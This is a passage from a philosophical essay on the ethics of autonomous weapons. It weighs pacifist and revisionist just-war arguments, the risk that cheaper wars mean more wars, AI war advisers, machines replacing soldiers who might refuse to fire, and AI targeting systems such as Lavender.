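This reply creates a problem for pacifists that matters for accurate weapons. Suppose a campaign consists of a thousand strikes, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing one civilian, so that about ten civilians will die. If we judge the strikes one at a time by the rule above, each needs to save only a hundredth of a life, and the whole campaign needs to save ten lives. If we judge the campaign as the near-certain killing of ten people, it needs to save a thousand. Pacifists who accept Bazargan's reply therefore have to judge whole campaigns rather than single strikes. Parkin does this, arguing that killing innocent people in war is a certainty and not a risk, even if nobody knows in advance who will die.

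Parkin argues that the duty not to kill need only be moderately stronger than the duty to save lives to rule out modern wars. If we may kill one innocent person only to save at least twenty, a war that killed 10,000 would have to save 200,000, and he thinks modern wars do not achieve anything like that. He cites an estimate that fighting killed 87 million people in the twentieth century, 54 million of them civilians. But this figure does not account for the deaths that fighting prevented, and Parkin admits that his doubts about whether the Allies should have fought the Second World War are far from conclusive. Bazargan thinks pacifists still need to justify such a high threshold.

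### Why ban this weapon and not the rifle?

If all war is wrong, killing someone with an autonomous weapon is wrong for the same reason as killing them with a rifle, because the victim has the same right to life in both cases. A pacifist can agree that the machine makes matters worse in some way, but opposition to war is an argument for general disarmament and gives no reason to ban autonomous weapons while armies keep their artillery.

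A pacifist could answer that nobody is about to abolish war and that a partial ban would be a step towards abolition. A treaty would remove at least one way of killing, and governments that had signed it might find it easier to sign another.

This answer overlooks what armies would use instead. Ord (2014), in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, makes this point about remotely piloted drones and says that much of his analysis would also apply to fully autonomous systems. If drones mostly replace bombers, they may reduce civilian deaths, and a treaty against them could bring the bombers back. If they mostly replace soldiers or police on the ground, who may be better at recognising the right person, they could increase civilian deaths. That increase is uncertain, because Ord cites preliminary figures from Pakistan in which drones killed about 17 intended targets for each civilian, compared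 with three or four for the army and special forces.

Another worry is that partial bans make war more tolerable and so help it survive. The political theorist Ian Clark reports a long-standing view that humane warfare undermines the goal of eliminating war. Ord cites two 1944 newspaper columns by George Orwell, who thought that civilians could support war only because it did not reach them, and that protecting them from bombing made war easier to wage.

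Pacifists don't have to go as far as Orwell, but they should ask whether a proposed ban would make war harder to start or merely less shocking. Banning an especially cruel weapon might only make war seem more acceptable, while banning one that lets governments fight without losing their own soldiers could make them more reluctant to fight. So for a pacifist, the case for banning autonomous weapons depends largely on whether these weapons would lead to more wars.

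### Weapons that spare civilians

Autonomous weapons pose a more immediate problem for contingent pacifists, who object to war because of the number of innocent people it kills. Defenders of these weapons promise to reduce that number, and Parkin accepts that drones and non-lethal weapons might one day do so.

Suppose that a war would save 100,000 people and kill 10,000 innocent ones. By his own threshold of twenty lives saved for each innocent person killed, the war is wrong, because it would need to save 200,000. If better weapons cut the deaths to 5,000, it would need to save only 100,000 and would just pass. A contingent pacifist who relies on such numbers must concede that the weapons could make some wars permissible. A conditional pacifist must concede this only if the weapons killed no innocent people at all. That is easiest to imagine in a battle between warships, where the ICRC also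 sees the least need for a ban.

This concession assumes that the innocent people in a war are its civilians. If most soldiers are innocent too, a machine that never hit a civilian would still be very efficient at killing innocent people.

The American drone campaign in Pakistan gives some idea of what accuracy achieves, although people, not machines, chose the targets. Parkin's *Pacifism and Targeted Killing as Force Short of War* cites the New America Foundation, which recorded 402 deadly strikes, 82 of which killed civilians, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which recorded 423, 135 of which killed civilians. On the average of the high and low estimates, civilians were between 10 and 21 per cent of the dead. But their share fell from around 95 per cent in 2006 to about 15 per cent in 2010 and 2 per cent from 2013.

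Parkin attributes the fall partly to better surveillance and accuracy, and partly to public concern about civilian deaths, which led to a decision to attack more specific targets with smaller missiles. He argues that the campaign, like a war, must be judged as a whole and not by its best years. He also notes that most of the dead were low-level militants who may not have posed a serious threat, so it is hard to say how many lives the strikes saved.

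Parkin nevertheless thinks pacifists could accept some very limited uses of force, such as killing an unjust leader without endangering bystanders. He worries that states will use force more often if it seems less harmful.

### When cheaper wars mean more wars

Ord explains this worry with the economic idea of equilibrium. A government's willingness to fight balances the lives, money and public support it loses by fighting. If a new weapon reduces those losses, the government "consumes" more war until the two balance again.

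Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would fight 10 wars over some long period and that each would kill 10,000 innocent people, for a total of 100,000. Autonomous weapons then halve the deaths in each war to 5,000. If the country still fights 10 wars, 50,000 innocent people die. But if having these weapons leads it to fight 25, then 125,000 die. The total is higher than it would have been without the weapons whenever the country fights more than 20 wars.

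In general, if the weapons reduce innocent deaths per war by a fraction *r*, total innocent deaths rise when the number of wars grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is a quarter, a one-third increase in wars cancels the benefit, but if *r* is nine-tenths, wars would have to become ten times as common. So the more innocent people the weapons spare in each war, the less likely extra wars are to outweigh the benefit.

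Economists would estimate how many more wars there would be from the elasticity, which compares the percentage change in the number of wars with the percentage change in their cost. Ord says that elasticities typically lie between zero and one. If the elasticity *e* is constant and the cost to the government falls to a fraction *c* of its old level, the number of wars grows by a factor of *c* to the power of −*e*. With an elasticity of one, halving the cost doubles the number of wars, so if deaths per war also halve, total deaths stay the same. With an elasticity of a half, halving the cost adds only about 41 per cent more wars, and the cost would have to fall to 16 per cent of its old level for 10 wars to become 25.

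In this calculation, *r* concerns innocent people, most of whom may be foreigners, while *c* concerns what the government and its voters care about. The worst weapon by this test would bring all of a country's soldiers home and do little to protect anybody else. Ord does not estimate the elasticity of war and says that philosophers need economists' help to do so.

He also sees limits to the argument:

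- Costs fall partly because fewer soldiers die, which is good in itself.
- Some additional wars might be worth fighting, such as an intervention to stop the genocide in Rwanda. A pacifist will give this less weight, but a contingent pacifist can't ignore it.
- The effect may be temporary. Every new weapon makes war cheaper for the first country to adopt it, or the country would not bother. Once its enemies have the weapon too, war may cost as much as before.

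Ord's most awkward point for campaigners is that the same reasoning applies to battlefield medicine. Blood transfusions and ambulances save soldiers, which makes war less deadly and probably leads to more of it. Ord takes this as a sign that people look for hidden harms only in technologies that already seem sinister, not as an absurd result that refutes the argument. The threshold effect alone therefore does not set autonomous weapons apart, though it probably counts more against a technology that replaces soldiers than against one that treats their wounds.

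Evidence that drones have had this effect is thin. Van der Linden (2016) argues in *Arguments against Drone Warfare* that drones help to make war normal, because citizens no longer have to make sacrifices for it. His example is NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, which needed no troops on the ground. He thinks this is partly why President Obama announced it without seeking authorisation from Congress. But NATO also relied on crewed aircraft in Libya, so the case shows at most what a government may do when it expects few casualties.

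### The case against the threshold effect

Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, reject the objection as it usually appears, which is as an application of the principles for going to war. The British Ministry of Defence sponsored their research, though that doesn't settle whether their arguments are good. They make four:

- Nobody can calculate the effect. Predicting the harm from one war is already difficult, and predicting it for a series of wars, each of which may change the next, is much harder.
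- Critics and defenders alike confuse proportionality with precision. A small blast radius is a property of a weapon, but proportionality depends on what a war is for and what it costs.
- New weapons change what war is. Comparing the number of wars before and after autonomous weapons may be like comparing different things.
- The principle of last resort still applies if war becomes tempting. Leaders who fight before trying other means act unjustly, but the fault is theirs and not the weapon's.

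The argument about last resort is correct but does little to reassure a pacifist. Leaders who start unjust wars are to blame, but that is no comfort to the people they kill, and it is a good reason not to tempt leaders. Blanchard and Taddeo are discussing what the principle requires, and they say explicitly that their analysis doesn't rule out the feared increase in wars. Pacifists can therefore reject the principle and still predict that increase.

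The argument about calculation is more damaging. The example above gives a clear answer only because its numbers are invented. Without estimates of the elasticity and of how many civilians the weapons would spare, nobody knows which side of the break-even point the world would be on. Defenders who promise fewer civilian deaths have the same problem, because they count the deaths in each war and assume that the number of wars will stay the same.

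A contingent pacifist can proceed without the numbers by adopting Bazargan's view that the harm a government commits should count for more than equal harm it fails to prevent. A policy of restraint can then be right even if it does not produce the best expected outcome, unless it would make things very much worse.

### AI advice on going to war

Autonomous weapons would reduce the losses that war brings to the side using them. AI could also change the losses that leaders expect. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) considers software that estimates the chance of winning a war or the risk that a limited strike will escalate. Renic argues from within just war theory, but his conclusions are useful to pacifists.

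Renic begins with the poor record of human judgement. Governments have usually overestimated their chances of winning and underestimated their losses. Experts can also make the opposite mistake, as in 2022, when many expected Ukraine to fall quickly. Software could process much more information and would not act out of fear or revenge. Even so, Renic expects it to make decisions worse.

Part of the reason is that analysts can count tanks and money, but not morale, determination or luck. Success also has no common scale. For Ukraine it might mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Software trained on past wars would therefore be comparing outcomes that are not alike. Renic thinks a good forecasting system would have correctly predicted, with certainty, a quick victory in Libya in 2011, but would not have helped anyone foresee the country's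 political collapse.

Renic's deeper worry is that leaders will stop asking what a war is for. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics, including counts of enemy dead, and underestimated the enemy's will to keep fighting. Renic also warns that fast software could encourage "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing. He recommends leaving time for political and moral argument, even if that is less efficient, and testing where in the process people lose the ability or inclination to overrule the system.

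Renic's argument is about likely effects, with no data on governments that have taken such advice. But it fits the version of pacifism that Bazargan finds most plausible, which rests on how often governments wrongly believe that their wars are just. Because fighting an unjust war is so terrible, a government with a record of mistakes or lies should adopt a strong presumption against war, even though it will then not fight some just wars. The presumption is weaker for a government with a good record. The exceptions are cases such as genocide where people can reliably confirm the facts without depending on the government.

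An AI adviser would therefore not earn a government much more trust. If the government supplies the data and chooses the questions, the adviser cannot independently check the government's claims. Wars are also too rare and too different from one another for anyone to learn easily from experience whether the adviser's forecasts are reliable. A confident forecast of a quick victory would lower the expected cost of war, which by Ord's reasoning should lead to more wars.

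### Soldiers who refuse to fire

So far nothing in pacifism has distinguished an autonomous weapon from other weapons that protect the side using them. The best candidate for such a distinction comes from what pacifists propose instead of war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most pacifists recommend resisting injustice actively but without violence, through methods such as strikes, boycotts and mass protest.

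Parkin argues that civil resistance often works better than war, and that states should pay for training and research in it. He relies on the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. In 2008 they reported that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Part of their explanation is that nonviolent movements attract more people and are better at persuading soldiers, police and officials to change sides.

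These figures do not show that a country could safely disband its army. The violent campaigns were mostly rebellions, not defensive wars by states, and nonviolent movements may be more common where a government is already weak. Parkin himself thinks nonviolence would be unlikely to work in some places, including the region of Pakistan hit by drone strikes. But the findings suggest that a ruler facing a large unarmed crowd depends on people who may refuse to shoot.

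An autonomous weapon would not refuse orders out of sympathy for the crowd. Human Rights Watch argues that most people have an innate resistance to killing, which a machine cannot share. If civil resistance succeeds partly because security forces defect, a government that could replace its riot police with machines would be harder to overthrow peacefully. This is an inference from Chenoweth and Stephan's findings. They did not test it, because their data end in 2006, before any government could have sent modern autonomous weapons against protesters.

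In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use autonomous weapons, and argues that the mere threat of them, especially from an abusive government, could frighten people out of protesting at all. A movement would then have no crowds with which to win over the soldiers.

Soldiers often do fire on crowds, so replacing them with machines would remove a protection that is already unreliable. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, also suggest that a future military system may be capable of refusing a manifestly unlawful order. Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks attacks that break its rules, is a simple example. But such a system protects a crowd only while the government leaves its rules in place, and a ruler prepared to shoot protesters could order engineers to remove those rules.

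The engineers could refuse, as could the officers who launch the weapons. Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that such weapons remain tools that people use against other people, and that they also change the armed forces that adopt them, including who holds power inside them. The important change here would be that a ruler who now needs thousands of soldiers to obey might need only a few dozen technicians, who are easier to choose for loyalty, pay well and watch. Remotely piloted drones already reduce this dependence somewhat, but a person still has to carry out each attack.

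This gives pacifists a reason to single out autonomous weapons, since a ruler can use them without finding people willing to fire, as rifles require. It applies to weapons that target people, but hardly at all to those that target warships or missiles. It also affects what a treaty should cover. The talks in Geneva have concentrated on armed conflict, but the crowds in this argument would mostly face police or soldiers in peacetime. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that applies to law enforcement as well as war, and a pacifist who relies on civil resistance has to want the same.

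## What changes if soldiers on the unjust side have no right to kill?

Pacifists object to the killing on both sides of a war, while revisionists object mainly to the killing done for an unjust cause. Revisionists therefore care most about who is using an autonomous weapon and why.

### Can a villain kill in self-defence?

McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, imagines that a villain attacks you for no good reason. His first attempt fails, and you fight back to save your life, which makes you a threat to his. Walzer thinks soldiers lose the right not to be attacked by becoming dangerous. If that were true of everybody, the villain would now be entitled to kill you in self-defence. Thomas Hobbes accepted this conclusion in the seventeenth century, but hardly anyone has since.

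The Open University's *McMahan's criticism of Walzer* gives the example of the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943, where Jews did everything they could to threaten the German soldiers who had come to take them to extermination camps. The resisters were dangerous to the soldiers, but that did not give the soldiers a right to kill them.

The argument against the moral equality of combatants then goes as follows:

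1. People do not lose their right not to be attacked by justifiably defending themselves or others.
2. Soldiers who resist aggression are justifiably defending themselves or others.
3. So these soldiers keep their right, and anyone who attacks them wrongs them.
4. The pressure and ignorance that lead soldiers to join an aggressor's army may excuse them, but do not make their attacks permissible.
5. So soldiers on the unjust side have no right to kill their opponents.

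Walzer accepts the first step for crime. He says that a thief who shoots a bank guard who is reaching for a gun is guilty of murder, because the thief had no right to rob the bank. But he thinks soldiers are different, since the state conscripts, persuades and deceives them until they have no real choice.

McMahan replies that these are at best excuses. An excuse removes the blame for a wrongful act but does not make the act permissible. He also thinks Walzer exaggerates the pressure.

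A defender of Walzer could say that soldiers act permissibly if they reasonably believe their war is just. McMahan answers that this would cover only a minority of soldiers, because people about to kill strangers have to check their reasons carefully and most soldiers don't. The same principle would also permit a pilot to bomb a children's hospital that he reasonably mistook for an arms depot.

Another defence is that armies, like courts, cannot work if their members obey only the orders they agree with. McMahan grants that an official may sometimes have to enforce an unjust law. But no official may execute a prisoner he knows to be innocent, and McMahan puts killing people who are rightly defending their country in the same category.

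McMahan also denies that an aggressor's soldiers can follow the rules of conduct, as Walzer thinks Rommel did. Proportionality requires them to weigh the harm they do against some good. A Nazi soldier could not do this, because a Nazi victory would not have been good. McMahan allows an exception when soldiers on the just side are about to do something wrong, such as massacring civilians. Soldiers on the unjust side may then use force to stop them if they cannot prevent it by ending their own war.

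The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff has tried to defend moral equality by pointing out that soldiers with a just cause also endanger innocent people. McMahan answers that many of them never do so during the whole war, so this reason does not justify attacking those soldiers.

### Responsibility instead of a uniform

For McMahan, people become legitimate targets by being morally responsible for a threat that nobody has a right to pose, and fighting does not by itself make them so. Lazar (2010) explains in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* that this responsibility can be very slight. Suppose a gunsmith legally sells a gun to a customer who then tries to shoot his former boss. Nobody would blame the gunsmith, but she is minimally responsible for the attack because she chose to sell weapons knowing that customers sometimes misuse them.

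People can also be heavily responsible without fighting. In 1954 executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the American government to organise a coup in Guatemala, whose elected government had nationalised some of the company's land. McMahan considers the executives at least as responsible as the soldiers who carried out the coup. He thinks killing the executives would have been permissible if it would have prevented the coup just as effectively.

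The degree of responsibility affects how much harm a defender may do. In Lazar's example, a woman catches a man stealing a precious vase. If he is fully to blame, she may break a bottle over his head. If he is barely responsible, she should tackle him instead and put up with some bruises. McMahan applies this to the first Gulf War and thinks the coalition should have taken greater risks to capture Iraqi conscripts than it took with the Republican Guard, who were more responsible for being there.

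### Lazar's dilemma

Lazar finds McMahan's case against moral equality persuasive but thinks McMahan's account of liability leads to one of two unacceptable positions, depending on how much responsibility a person must have to be liable.

If the bar for being liable to be killed is high, many soldiers on the unjust side don't meet it. An American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 and carries between 60 and 80 aircraft, so few of the crew attack anyone themselves. Other soldiers have good excuses. Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion in both Gulf Wars, and ordinary soldiers rarely see the intelligence their governments base decisions on. An army cannot tell in battle which of its enemies are excused, so it would inevitably kill many people who are not liable. Anyone who accepts the high bar should therefore be a contingent pacifist.

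If the bar for liability is low enough to include these soldiers, it also includes civilians who voted for the government, paid for its weapons or taught mathematics to a future gunner. In Lazar's example, a country that is a victim of aggression can either win a conventional war at the cost of 20,000 lives on its own side, or destroy the aggressor's economic, political and social institutions, killing 72,000 adults and 18,000 children but losing none of its own people. If the adults are liable, their deaths don't count against the second plan. The government should then choose the massacre, because the deaths of 18,000 children are fewer than the 20,000 deaths on its own side.

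McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, replies that liability depends not only on responsibility but also on how much a person contributes to the harm, how likely the harm is, and how far attacking that person would reduce it. Soldiers who go armed into a war zone are prepared to kill, even if they never fire. A civilian's vote almost never changes an election, and taxes are compulsory and pay mostly for worthwhile things. He compares the soldiers to a driver who intends to run you over, and the civilians to the ordinary drivers in your area, who also put you at some risk. Killing civilians rarely stops an attack, except by frightening the survivors into surrender.

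This reply separates the infantryman from the taxpayer fairly well. It is less convincing about people in between, such as a ship's cook or a worker in an arms factory, and Lazar's example stipulates that the attack on institutions would win the war. In *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, Christian Barry and Lars Christie require more for liability than McMahan does, and hold that blameless soldiers are not liable even if their cause is unjust. That avoids exposing civilians to attack but brings back the problem of fighting an army that includes many blameless people. Walzer and McMahan both start from individual rights, as Dill and Shue observe in *Limiting the Killing in War*, but Lazar concludes that such rights are a poor basis for the ethics of war.

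The dilemma also affects autonomous weapons. If the bar for liability is high, a machine that attacked only enemy soldiers would still kill many people who were not liable, unless it had more information about them than their uniforms provide. If the bar is low, Lazar points out, the just side could put its soldiers' safety ahead of enemy civilians' lives, for example by dropping unguided bombs from high altitude instead of sending troops in to mark targets with lasers. The just side could also excuse careless autonomous weapons, so long as they kept its own soldiers out of danger.

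### Weapons for the victims of aggression

Revisionists have an unusually strong reason to protect soldiers who fight for a just cause. Traditionalists regard these soldiers' deaths as a loss, but think that enemies who kill them in a fair fight do not wrong them. McMahan thinks each of these killings is a wrong, much like the murder of a bank guard.

This supports the principle of unnecessary risk, which Bradley Strawser proposed in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones. The principle holds that a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal danger that it could avoid while still completing the mission. Strawser concluded that armies must use drones instead of crewed aircraft whenever they can do so without a significant loss of capability. He applied this only to just actions. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) suggests why, observing that the duty to keep soldiers out of danger seems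 less compelling when their objective is unjust. An aggressor can protect its troops more simply by withdrawing them.

Strawser does not extend the principle to autonomous weapons. He thinks the objections to them outweigh it, and he told UConn Today in *Zeroing in on Drones* that a morally responsible person has to be involved in a strike. The philosopher Erich Riesen disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He argues that soldiers also need protection from trauma and guilt, which drone pilots still suffer. He thinks states would have strong moral reasons to use an autonomous weapon that obeyed the laws of war as reliably as the average system under human control.

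Riesen argues, in part, that guilt is less bad when more people share it. He thinks its badness grows faster than its amount, as with pain. Suppose, as an invented example, that badness equals the square of the amount. One soldier with 100 units of guilt would then count as 10,000, while 100 engineers, officers and officials with one unit each would together count as 100. This part of the argument applies equally to an aggressor's army, so it is not part of the revisionist case, and revisionists have reason to distrust it.

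Machines could also make it easier for the just side to treat conscripts gently. Lazar objects that a soldier who takes extra risks to spare conscripts may die, which is much worse than the bruises in the vase example. A robot could take those risks instead, as Arkin argued, and Riesen suggests that it could also use non-lethal weapons. He cites the engineer John Canning's proposal for a machine that would attack weapons rather than the people holding them. If McMahan is right that defenders owe restraint to barely responsible enemies, a defender with such machines would have little excuse for killing those enemies when it could disarm or capture them.

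States could also send autonomous weapons to victims of aggression, as Wood (2022) proposes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*. The main example is Ukraine, to which NATO governments had sent arms but no troops because they feared a war with Russia. Wood argues that autonomous weapons could do some of what troops would do without the same danger of escalation. Weapons that target tanks or aircraft could hold part of the front while Ukrainian soldiers fought elsewhere, which would help because Russia had about five times as many active personnel.

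Some of the systems would need only small changes. Ukrainian soldiers have already used a British and Swedish anti-tank missile that takes less than a day to learn. It has to lock on to a tank before launch, and Wood suggests a version that a soldier could fire in the rough direction of enemy armour and that would then find a target itself. He also suggests guarding a border with weapons that attack only vehicles 20 kilometres inside it, and announcing this publicly so that they work like a marked minefield.

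Russia could announce that it would treat such deliveries as an act of war. Wood thinks few states would want that rule, because so many ordinary munitions count as autonomous that selling arms would draw the seller into other countries' wars. He does not rely on McMahan's theory, but it supports his proposal, which would let Ukraine defend itself while killing fewer people who are not liable to be killed. The proposal's weakness is that every government that arms an ally believes, or says, that the ally is the victim. The weapons may also outlast the war, and a later government may use them for something worse.

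### The same weapon in the aggressor's hands

Wood describes a weapon that would attack only people in enemy uniform who are visibly armed and standing upright. Soldiers could surrender by dropping their rifles, and the wounded would usually be spared because they would be lying down. If Ukraine used it against the invasion, revisionists would say that most of its victims were liable to attack. If Russia used the same weapon, it would pick out Ukrainian soldiers just as reliably, and they have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked.

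Every use of an autonomous weapon to advance an unjust war is therefore wrong, as is every rifle shot fired for the same purpose, because the cause is unjust. McMahan's exception also applies to machines. If the just side fires a missile at a block of flats, the unjust side may use an automatic gun to shoot it down.

Restraint still matters on the unjust side, although it does not make the killing permissible. McMahan repeats a story about the philosopher Derek Parfit's mother, whose boat was held up by bandits on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose between losing her engagement ring and her wedding ring. They were better than bandits who took everything, but they were still robbing her. An ethical governor like Arkin's would similarly restrain an aggressor's robots without making their killing permissible.

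If soldiers on the unjust side have no right to kill, a ban on autonomous weapons looks misdirected. It would forbid one kind of weapon to soldiers who have no right to use any, and deny it to the just side, which might need it.

### A contract between enemies

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins do make an argument specific to autonomous weapons. They try to explain why many people find it worse to be killed by a robot than by a soldier, even if the robot never hits the wrong person.

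Skerker and colleagues begin with the duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. A tourist who has to obey the local police gives up some freedom so that the police can protect other people. In war, soldiers have a similar duty towards armies that protect other countries. Soldiers who volunteer can therefore be understood as giving up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who give up the same right in return. Neither side then wrongs the other by fighting within the rules. Skerker and colleagues call this the martial contract and use it to explain the moral equality of soldiers.

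A person can cede such a right only to someone who can have duties. Having duties requires understanding why life matters, which on this view comes from having plans of one's own and knowing that one will die. A machine has neither, so nobody can cede a right to it. An officer also cannot pass on his permission to kill, just as an accountant who may see a client's finances may not send them to another firm without her agreement. An officer who launches a sophisticated autonomous weapon therefore breaks the contract with the people it kills. An officer who fires a missile does not, because he chooses the target himself.

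Skerker and colleagues accept that simple autonomous weapons are just tools, so their objection does not cover most autonomous weapons in use today. They also leave open whether the objection outweighs the lives that autonomous weapons might save.

The argument fails in McMahan's theory, because his theory has no contract. An aggressor's soldier becomes liable to attack through his own conduct, without ceding a right to anyone, so it doesn't matter whether his attacker could have received one. If a householder sets a trained dog on an armed robber because nothing gentler will stop him, the robber has little ground for complaint, even though the dog doesn't understand the value of life and he never agreed to fight it. Skerker and colleagues say that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked. A revisionist would say that depends on whether those soldiers were fighting for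 the unjust side.

On McMahan's view, soldiers resisting aggression keep their right not to be killed, so they have the same complaint whether a robot or a human sniper shoots them.

Skerker and colleagues would probably object by appealing to the duty to support just institutions. They think this duty holds even when a generally good institution does something unjust, much as people should keep paying taxes for schools that adopt one dubious curriculum. McMahan's example of the innocent prisoner is a strong reply. If the duty doesn't permit an official to execute one innocent person, it is unlikely to require the people of an invaded country to give the invaders a right to kill them.

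The paper doesn't try to prove that soldiers on opposing sides are moral equals, because its aim is to explain an intuition. One author, who has spent his career working with the American military, reports that soldiers overwhelmingly believe in this equality. So the paper may still be right about why people are horrified by killer robots. But if McMahan is right, the horror rests on a mistake about war, and it can support a ban only as a widely shared attitude that lawmakers may want to respect.

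### An army with nobody to refuse

Revisionists have a different reason to worry about autonomous weapons, which comes from their hope that soldiers will refuse to fight in unjust wars. The Mises Institute's review of McMahan's 2009 book, *Killing in War*, quotes his concern that belief in moral equality makes it easier to fight "without qualms about whether the war is unjust". He expects that if soldiers believed fighting in an unjust war was wrong, more of them would refuse and governments would find such wars harder to fight.

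McMahan (2007) concludes in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants* that a soldier who is unsure whether a war is just has a reason to refuse rather than to obey. He reasons that wars are rarely if ever just on both sides and are sometimes unjust on both, so in 100 wars between two armies, at most about 100 of the 200 armies had a just cause, and probably fewer. People are also more likely to mistake an unjust war for a just one than the reverse, so soldiers who judged for themselves would mostly be refusing unjust wars.

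Lazar doubts that the effect would be so one-sided. Refusing to fight a just war can mean letting innocent people die. Even the war against Hitler required conscription. Lazar thinks the interventions in Kosovo and Sierra Leone might never have happened if soldiers had followed McMahan's advice.

A government with a machine army would not have to persuade soldiers that its cause was just. It would still need commanders and technicians, but far fewer of them than soldiers. The same is true of a ruler who uses machines against protesters. A soldier who expects to feel guilty has a reason to ask what the war is for, so the reduction in guilt that Riesen welcomes is less clearly a benefit here. If the guilt is split among hundreds of engineers and officials, each may feel too little to ask that question.

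Whether replacing soldiers with machines helps aggressors more than defenders depends on which wars soldiers are reluctant to fight, a point on which McMahan and Lazar disagree. If soldiers mostly refuse unjust wars, machines remove an obstacle that mainly hinders aggressors. If soldiers are also reluctant to fight just wars, machines make those easier to wage too. Wood welcomes this for humanitarian interventions, recalling that the United States stayed out of Rwanda after losing nineteen servicemen in Somalia.

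Soldiers' refusal to fight has seldom been much of an obstacle to war. McMahan himself remarks on how easily governments get people to fight even in the most unjust wars. Autonomous weapons therefore threaten a check that is still weak, though revisionists hope to strengthen it. The worry is greatest for machines that could replace infantry in taking and holding territory. An automatic gun that protects a warship from missiles replaces few people who might have refused.

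### A ban that binds both sides

McMahan distinguishes the laws of war from what he calls the deep morality of war, which includes his account of liability. In his view, the laws are conventions that states should judge by their effects. Like most revisionists, he wants them to treat both sides equally, because the unjust side would also claim any extra permission given to the just side. Skerker and colleagues also reject one-sided permissions, because no international body can say with authority which side is just. McMahan denies that such practical problems show anything about who has a right to kill.

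Law and morality can differ sharply on punishment. McMahan thinks some soldiers may deserve punishment merely for fighting in an unjust war, but he argues that trying them would be disastrous. No court could give a whole army fair trials, the winners would always declare their own war just, and soldiers who expected punishment would be less willing to surrender.

His example of a useful convention is the ban on poison gas. He does not find it obvious that gas is morally worse than artillery if armies use it only on the battlefield, but he thinks everyone would be worse off without the taboo. A revisionist can reason the same way about autonomous weapons. A soldier defending his country might do nothing wrong, in the deep sense, by using one. A treaty could still be worth having if the weapons would otherwise spread to aggressors and let them fight without recruiting willing soldiers.

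Walzer objects that people will not accept a limit in war just because it is useful; it must also match their sense of what is right. McMahan admits that he is unsure what to say if this is true. This may be less of a problem for autonomous weapons, because people already feel the aversion that Skerker and colleagues describe, even if its basis is mistaken.

A revisionist should find the harm done by a ban harder to accept than a traditional theorist would. An equal ban takes the same weapons from the victim and the aggressor, and the soldiers the victim loses as a result had a right to live. The ban is worth those deaths only if it hinders aggressors more than victims, and this could go either way. Ukraine, with fewer soldiers than Russia, might have gained more from autonomous weapons, while a government that struggles to recruit for an unpopular war of conquest would lose more without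 them.

McMahan also thinks that when one side breaks a convention of this kind, the other may no longer have a duty to keep it. That would free a country to use autonomous weapons if its invader used them first, but this would help little unless the country could obtain them before it lost the war.

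## Can AI find out who may be killed?

Lazar's dilemma is hard to escape partly because armies know little about the people they fight. If liability depends on responsibility for an unjust threat, an attacker needs to know what each target has done, whether he had a choice, and how much danger he adds. A soldier in battle sees a uniform, and members of an armed group may not wear one.

AI targeting systems can search the phone records, messages and photographs of a whole population and rate each person separately. If these systems could distinguish a willing aggressor from someone forced into the war, a revisionist could keep a strict standard of liability without becoming a pacifist.

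### From armies to individuals

Armies began to single out individuals before they had such software. In *The Individualisation of War*, the political scientist Jennifer Welsh (2019) argues that individuals have come to matter more, relative to states and other collective bodies, when people explain and judge wars. Individuals may be owed protection, liable to attack because of what they have done, or subject to punishment by courts. Welsh traces the change to human rights law and to new technology, especially drones that can kill one particular person.

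Under the laws of war, whether someone may be attacked depends mostly on whether he belongs to a fighting force. A soldier is a lawful target even when he is asleep, while a civilian is a lawful target only if he takes part in the fighting. Welsh cites the stricter rules of engagement that British forces followed in Afghanistan, which let them attack an enemy only if he posed an imminent threat to someone. A soldier can apply that test by watching what the other person does.

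Drone operators can watch one person for much longer, but Welsh notes that governments choose their targets in secret, rely on intelligence that may be wrong, and use questionable definitions of a combatant. In American "signature strikes", operators had weapons that could hit one person, but they attacked people because of how they behaved, without confirming who they were. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* reports that in Pakistan and Yemen, people were sometimes attacked just for being men of military age living in a particular town, a description that fit thousands.

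### Lavender

The best-documented attempt to rate individuals with AI is Lavender, which Israel's military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. His report, *‘Lavender’*, appeared in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call.

According to these officers, Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everybody else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests characteristics it could look for, such as belonging to a WhatsApp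 group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the method was "positive unlabeled learning". Most classifiers learn from labelled examples of each kind, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Here the army had labels only for people it already suspected. Everyone else, a mixture of civilians and undiscovered fighters, was unlabelled, and the algorithm searched this group for people who resembled the suspects.

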